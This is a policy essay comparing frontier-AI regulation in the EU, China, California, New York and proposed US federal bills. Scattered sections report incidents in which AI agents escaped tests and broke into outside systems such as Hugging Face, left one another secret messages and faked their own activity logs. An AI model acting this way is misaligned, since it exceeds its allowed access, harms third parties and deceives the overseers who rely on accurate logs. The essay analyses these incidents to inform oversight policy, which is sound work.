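A developer does not need the Office's approval to release a model, so the Act is closer to bank supervision than to reactor licensing. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models, must also look for and reduce large-scale dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these dangers as cyberattacks, loss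 of control, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

A European Commission inquiry usually starts with a request for information. A developer can be fined just for refusing one, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). If documents don't settle the question, the Commission can test the model or appoint outside experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission ask for everything a developer's own employees can access, including the weights and source code. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the tests, which helps keep the test questions secret.

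The Commission can then require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) sets out these measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had a similar effect, but the EU's power comes from a statute written for AI models, and companies can challenge its use in the EU's courts.

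### A year of duties without enforcement

Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists in the year between. The Commission stated in its August 2026 notice that the panel had only "recently" held its first meeting, so the panel could not have contributed much.

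The weakness of this arrangement became obvious after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. EU officials spent months seeking access to it. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI volunteered access to one of its models, while Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came too late. Anthropic did offer that agency access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission could only wait for such offers, much as the SEC had depended on the investment banks' consent.

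### How the Act is meant to stay current

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's copy of the provision, *Art. 52 AI Act*. The Commission can update the threshold through a "delegated act", a rule that amends technical details of a statute. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model is as capable as those above it.

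The Act's safety duties are broad, and a code of practice spells them out. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. They finished ten weeks after the statutory deadline and three weeks before the duties began. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to decide in advance which risks it will not accept, to send the Office a report on each of its most advanced models, and to report serious incidents within fixed periods.

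Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is easier to revise than a statute because Parliament does not have to vote on it, but it is also weaker. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that codes of this kind have "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act. A company that rejects the code must show in some other way that it meets its duties.

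The 60-member scientific panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which can lead to a designation or an evaluation. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs support from at least a simple majority of members, so an expert who spots a problem must persuade 30 colleagues. People who work with a developer can report problems more quickly through a confidential whistleblower channel that the Office has opened.

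### How long would one update take?

Suppose the Office finds that models trained with half the threshold amount of computing can now help hackers as much as last year's frontier models could, so it wants to lower the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations.

Staff would first collect evidence and write a draft, which could take three to six months. The Commission must consult experts from each of the 27 member states, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. These steps, internal approval and translation would probably add two or three months. After the Commission adopts the act, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months, according to the European Commission's *Article 97*, and either can block the act. If neither blocks it, the act enters into force.

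The total is between eight months and a little over a year. This is an estimate, since the European Commission's *Article 51* still gave the original threshold in the text of July 27, 2026. But it is well below the two to five years that a first American rule on frontier models could be expected to take. The Commission doesn't have to answer every comment in writing. The objection period also has a fixed end, whereas OIRA can keep a rule well past its 90-day limit. During the update, the Office could designate the most worrying models individually, though each designation would need its own evidence.

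### Seventy people for the whole frontier

A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026. The two most relevant teams were small, with 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. They oversee some of the richest companies in the world, and the compliance team also handles other parts of the Act. The FAA, similarly short of staff, delegated more of its work to Boeing.

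The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reported that the posts the Commission was advertising for the two teams were contract positions. That fits poorly with the call Parliament and the Council had just made for enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

Hiring is difficult because the Commission competes with developers for the same people. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes how the Commission plans to fill the gap with the scientific panel and specialist safety firms. The rules on evaluations require officials to consider whether an outside expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it could exclude some of the few firms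 that know how to test frontier models.

With about 70 staff, the Office also has to choose which risks to focus on, because it cannot cover them all thoroughly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies building the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned Bertuzzi against devoting all its resources to hacking and loss of control, because the Act also protects people from discrimination and other violations of their rights.

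### Four months of enforcement

The Office faced its first serious case before its powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic reported that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that both companies were in talks with the Commission by July 31.

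On August 24, three weeks after its powers began, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies received one, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and most of the questions concerned safety and copyright. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A request does not open a formal investigation, but it can lead to one.

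On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier threatened stronger action, saying that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and that the EU could recall a model in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers this the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

It is unclear whether the Act covers those incidents, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. The Commission can argue that the Act expects developers of systemic-risk models to manage risks throughout a model's life. The exemption also would not protect a company that had already released the model it was testing. But if the model was unreleased,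 a court might well read the exemption literally and find that the Act does not cover the incident.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from researchers and campaigners urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and removals from the market, and to check companies' claims rather than rely on their declarations. Four months is not long for a first case against companies that can afford to fight it, but similar caution among supervisors let Silicon Valley Bank's problems grow. Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

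### The rules that the EU postponed

The rest of the Act has gone less smoothly. Its strictest duties for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But private standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for how companies should comply. And by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their national contact points.

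On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the first of these duties would have applied. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place, widened the AI Office's authority and banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

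Like the American hazardous waste law of 1984, the AI Act had an automatic default, since its high-risk duties would have applied on fixed dates even without standards. EU lawmakers postponed those dates. They had good reasons to spare companies from rules that nobody had explained, but companies now have reason to expect that difficult deadlines will be postponed. The EU also showed that it can act quickly under pressure, amending a statute in about eight months, roughly as long as the quickest change to the computing threshold would take.

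### How China wrote its chatbot rules in three months

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices what Chinese people can read and publish online. It is both a government agency and an office of the Communist Party, and it reports to a Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. It usually regulates one application of AI at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media, took effect in January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

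On April 11, 2023, the CAC published draft measures for generative AI and took public comments until May 10. It issued the final text with six other government bodies on July 13, and the measures took effect on August 15. Pierce's objection to counting from the proposal matters little here, because the final text came less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has pointed out that the CAC also reuses its own tools. The 2022 rules had created a registry of algorithms, so the new measures could refer to it.

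The comment period made a real difference. The draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final text asks for "effective measures" to improve accuracy. The CAC made these other changes:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products that serve the public | Services offered to the public in mainland China; research and internal use exempt |
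| Training data | Provider guarantees that data are true and accurate | Provider takes steps to improve data quality |
| Users' identity | Real names required | Requirement dropped |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the problem promptly, with no fixed period |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | Penalties left mostly to existing laws |

Companies and academics criticised the draft, and ministries responsible for economic growth joined the CAC in issuing the final version. Both probably helped to soften the final version, though it kept the ban on content that threatens state power or national unity.

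### Filing a model

A company must complete a security assessment and a filing before it releases a chatbot that could influence public opinion. It submits its own safety tests and details of its training data to the provincial branch of the CAC. Officials may test the model with their own questions before the application goes to Beijing. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public from August 31, 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect. The CAC had listed 302 filed services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Apps that use a model someone else has already filed need only a simpler registration.

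A Chinese technical standard published in February 2024 requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. When its staff check a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The EU's AI Office has no such clear numbers. But the 31 risks are mostly political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights, so a model could pass every test and still be very good at hacking.

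The CAC has kept adding rules. In March 2025, six months after publishing a draft, it issued measures on labelling AI-generated content. Since September 1, 2025, providers have had to label such content visibly where it could mislead people and put a hidden label in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden label. A national version of the testing standard took effect in November 2025. In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for AI companions, with comments open until January 25, 2026. The draft would require services to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over if a user talks of suicide. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, includes provisions on AI for the first time, covering state support for research and better monitoring of risks. The government had planned a general AI law but left it out of its 2025 legislative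 program.

### What the speed costs

Chinese companies often learn what a rule means by trying to comply with it. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model had failed its first review for unclear reasons. The company asked its competitors what to change, guessed, and passed on the second attempt after several months. A rule written in three months can therefore leave a company uncertain for many more months, and the time from draft to final text does not include this period.

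The legal status of filing is vague. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a licence through its own rules. Yet a company that launches a public chatbot without completing a filing risks losing the service, even though "filing" sounds like sending in a form. In July 2026, American officials similarly denied that GPT-5.6 had needed their permission.

Chinese courts do little to check the CAC. A company can sue over a decision that affects it directly, but if it will need the CAC's approval for its next model, it has a strong reason not to. The Administrative Litigation Law bars suits against rules of general application, so no judge can strike down the 2023 measures. The CAC also does not have to publish a reply to comments. Because it answers to the Party, it can use the chatbot filing system to suppress political speech, and no independent court can stop it.

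### Which steps take the time

An agency can write a rule for AI in three months, so agencies are not inherently slow. The CAC did not have to write a detailed cost-benefit analysis, answer each objection or prepare to defend its reasoning before a judge. American agencies do all of this, and they spend much of their time on it before they publish a proposal. The EU is in between. It could change the computing threshold without most of the American paperwork, but it would have to wait at least three months for a possible veto. Its high-risk rules were late because private standards bodies and national governments each had to finish work first.

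Court review and a veto with a fixed deadline are worth more than waiting for outside bodies with no firm deadline. Court review protects companies and the public from arbitrary decisions, and China's example suggests that its absence harms even firms that never sue. The veto keeps elected politicians in control and adds only a few months. Narrow rules also help, because a rule that changes one number or requires one kind of label has fewer opponents and fewer possible mistakes than a rule for all of AI.

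Faster rulemaking would not have helped the AI Office respond to the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins. Developers' duties under the AI Act had already applied for almost a year when the two companies disclosed the break-ins, and within weeks the Office could enforce those duties. Even then, it lacked staff, experience with frontier models and a clear answer on whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test.

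## State AI laws in California and New York

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but three states have. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later, and Illinois has adopted a similar law. California and New York require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but not to get the state's approval before releasing a model. California divided the work of administering its law among existing offices, while New York created an office inside its financial regulator and gave it the power to write rules.

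### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required leading AI companies to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut down their models, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the new bill's approach "very light-touch". Wiener introduced it in January 2025 and Newsom signed it that September, so California had a binding law within a year, sooner than a federal agency could be expected to finish a first rule on frontier models.

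### What developers must publish

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. President Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold, and both leave out capable models trained with less computing. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

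A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers and how it protects the model's weights. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

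California lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, but a company that breaks its published framework violates the law. The company may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore relax a threshold before explaining why, much as Silicon Valley Bank did with its risk assumptions.

When a developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include the results of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details. The law also forbids developers from punishing safety staff who warn the attorney general or federal authorities about a serious danger.

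### Who does the work in California

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

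Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fines are far higher.

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services write only one kind of rule, which accepts a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's if the federal one is about as strict or stricter. Only the legislature can change the law's definitions, though from January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so an update recommended this winter would probably take effect in January 2028. The European Commission could probably change its computing threshold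 somewhat faster.

### New York's office in a financial regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, repealed the original text and replaced it with text that closely follows California's law.

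The changes made the law weaker. The original required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the final version does not. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to a tenth of those amounts, as AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* records. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from SB 53 in several ways:

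| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it happened |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Developer may choose another reasonable schedule | Office must agree to any other schedule |
| Registration | None | Renewed at least every two years |
| Who pays for oversight | The state | Large developers, in shares |
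| New reporting duties | Need a new statute | Office can add them by rule |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection | In the same law | None in the act |

To develop or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and contacts and pay its share of the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. This is registration rather than licensing, because the developer does not have to show that its model is safe. The fees are compulsory, like those of the NRC.

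The rule-making power is the most important difference. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law), the office can issue rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. For instance, it could ask for a detailed follow-up after an incident. It would have trouble using this power to make models pass a test before release, since the act is about disclosure.

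New York put the office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's acting head, Kaitlin Asrow, argued that it already had experience balancing innovation with safeguards, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. It also helped that the department already required financial companies to report cyberattacks within 72 hours and charged the industry for the cost of supervision, since the RAISE Act has similar requirements. Narayan (2026) adds in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential AI reports through a platform that financial regulators already have.

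But experience with confidential records does not teach anyone how to test a model, and the office has had little time to hire people who can. Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened on November 10 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), about seven weeks before the law takes effect. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James, who will bring any lawsuits for penalties, announced her own AI unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

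### The incident that California's law missed

SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

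Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had explained why in July. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as a death caused by a model that its developer could not control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

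Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face case might meet some of these conditions but doubted it met all of them. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. But in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions, and a single break-in with limited damage was weak evidence of a higher risk of catastrophe.

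In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to show. They also illustrate the flaw in the definition, because a developer has to establish the most important facts before it knows whether it must report anything. The state had to learn those facts from investigators whom OpenAI chose to let in. The investigators agreed to examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to judge how well the company's safeguards had worked.

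Even a compulsory report would have added little, because SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand more. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the break-in, and Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

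### What the state could not verify

The public can read the companies' frameworks and transparency reports, but incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The first anonymized summaries of incidents and whistleblower complaints are not due until January 1, 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted before the law took effect that, without a systematic way to check compliance, the state would have to rely on news stories, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

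*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues published in November, is more favorable. They think policymakers know too little about AI to write detailed requirements now, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

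So far California has trusted AI companies far more than it has verified their claims. Singer and colleagues want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow very fast. Ten months after the law took effect, they still list as open questions which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. Sorting these reports matters more than it may seem, as the NRC's overlooked warning before Three Mile Island showed. One of the Carnegie report's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, though another has gone to Anthropic.

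Newsom has accepted part of the criticism. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to speed up work on new laws about AI auditors, including the voluntary scheme in SB 813. Moses writes that the agencies also had until November 16 to recommend whether to make outside verification mandatory, place auditors inside companies, require kill switches and widen incident reporting. Some of these ideas were in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

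### Washington's attempts to displace state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress, through an executive order on December 11, 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. As Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* makes clear, the order does not itself cancel any state law. Only a federal statute, a valid agency rule or the Constitution can override one.

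The order instead told officials to pressure the states. The Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, to challenge state laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws, and agencies were to consider withholding some grants from states that had them, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*.

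The task force has three main arguments against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and two are weak. It can argue that they conflict with federal law, but there is no federal statute on frontier models. It can argue that they burden interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the pork sold there came from other states. The third, free speech, is stronger. Latham & Watkins notes that the order singles out laws that make developers disclose information in violation of their constitutional rights. Both statutes are based on disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define hate speech and disinformation. A state has a better case for requiring facts about safety tests than opinions on controversial speech, but a framework contains judgments about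 risk as well as facts.

The results so far are modest. The task force's first court action was to join a lawsuit that Elon Musk's xAI filed in April 2026 against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The order did not stop Illinois from passing its own frontier law in mid-2026 or New York from opening registration in November, but it may still discourage stricter laws. Moses expects federal resistance to any state that sets a safety standard models must meet before release. Some bills in Congress would also preempt state laws.

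### Useful experiments or conflicting rules?

According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the order's main objection is that companies, especially start-ups, cannot cope with a "patchwork" of state rules. That is a fair concern about laws such as Colorado's, which reach many ordinary businesses that use AI in hiring or lending, but it does not describe the frontier laws well. Few start-ups train models above 10²⁶ operations, and those that do are exempt from most of the duties if their revenue is less than $500 million.

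Large developers do not face much conflict either. California and New York define a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in the same words. They also require nearly the same frameworks and transparency reports, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls identical. But California asks how a developer "approaches" each subject, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so New York could reject a vague framework that California would accept. A company can satisfy both with one detailed document, and a report filed within 72 hours also meets the 15-day deadline. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed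 the state laws as the basis of a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

The federal government could remove much of the remaining duplication without overriding state law, because both states may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own. New York would still want copies of the reports.

But laws this similar do little to test different approaches. Illinois copied the same definition of a critical safety incident, so all three laws have the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed. If one state had required reports of any unauthorized break-in by a model, officials elsewhere could have compared the results. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument works for safety practices, but the list of reportable incidents is itself a detailed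 rule, and it was out of date within months.

The states may learn more from their differences. Illinois requires large developers to hire independent auditors, so its experience will show whether audits find problems that companies' own reports leave out. New York's office could probably issue a rule requiring reports of break-ins that injure nobody, while California would need a new statute. But if other states create similar offices and each writes its own rules, developers could eventually face the conflicting requirements they fear.

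States are also badly placed to act on the most dangerous findings. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead on threats to national security, because states often lack the expertise and resources. Early signs of such a threat may well appear in the summaries of models that companies use only internally. New York's office may pass those summaries to other government bodies. SB 53 provides for forwarding incident and whistleblower reports but does not mention the summaries, so a warning could stay with a state emergency office that has no power to restrict the model.

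## Bills to create a federal AI regulator

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would let the federal government stop the release of a dangerous model: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The proposals differ on who would test the models and whether every release would need permission.

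### Earlier proposals for an AI agency

Legal scholars were designing AI agencies years before ChatGPT. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposed one whose experts would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but the maker of one would be liable for any harm it caused, however careful the maker had been. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. California's SB 813 later proposed a similar arrangement.

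In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed a stricter agency, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. It would classify algorithms by how dangerous they were and how hard they were to understand. Most would only have to meet standards or disclosure requirements, but the riskiest would need approval, based on trials, before they could be sold. Tutt thought lawsuits would come too late and victims would struggle to prove why an opaque system had failed.

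In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licences of companies that broke safety standards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the politics then turned against such ideas. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

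The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework in September 2023 that included an independent licensing body. Two years later they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would start with testing at the Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy a covered system without taking part, and the penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity.

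The department would then use the test results to draft a plan for permanent regulation. Under the text introduced in the U.S. Senate, the plan would include recommendations on standards and licensing, based on test findings about, for example, models that copy themselves or automate AI research. It is sensible to collect evidence before deciding what a licence should require. But Congress has not yet passed the bill, and it would have to pass a second law to put the plan into effect.

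### From one draft to three bills

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state AI laws. According to the legal research institute LawAI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have written CAISI into law, required frontier developers to disclose information and undergo outside audits, and protected whistleblowers. In exchange, it would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

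The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the compromise within hours, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. The sponsors then introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out.

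The summer's break-ins led lawmakers to seek stronger AI rules. After OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would still override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

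Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. She says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new version. On December 2, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws, although preemption was central to June's bipartisan draft. Maloy, who represents Utah, praised SAFE for letting her state set its own safeguards. Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

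### How the three differ

The comparison below draws on Hashim and colleagues' account of the December texts.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE (draft) | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Schiff |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Federal safety standard | None that binds | Set by the government | Developer must qualify for approval |
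| Permission to release | Not needed in general | Not a general licence, but the model must meet the standards | Needed for advanced models |
| How the government stops a model | Power to block dangerous models | Commerce secretary can block release or order a halt | Refuses approval |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The July version of FRONTIER detailed how private verification would work. An under secretary of commerce would receive the verifiers' reports, which would be exempt from public records requests. Duties would increase with developer size, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among them. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section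 by Section* (2026). California's SB 53 has the same maximum per violation but does not apply it per day.

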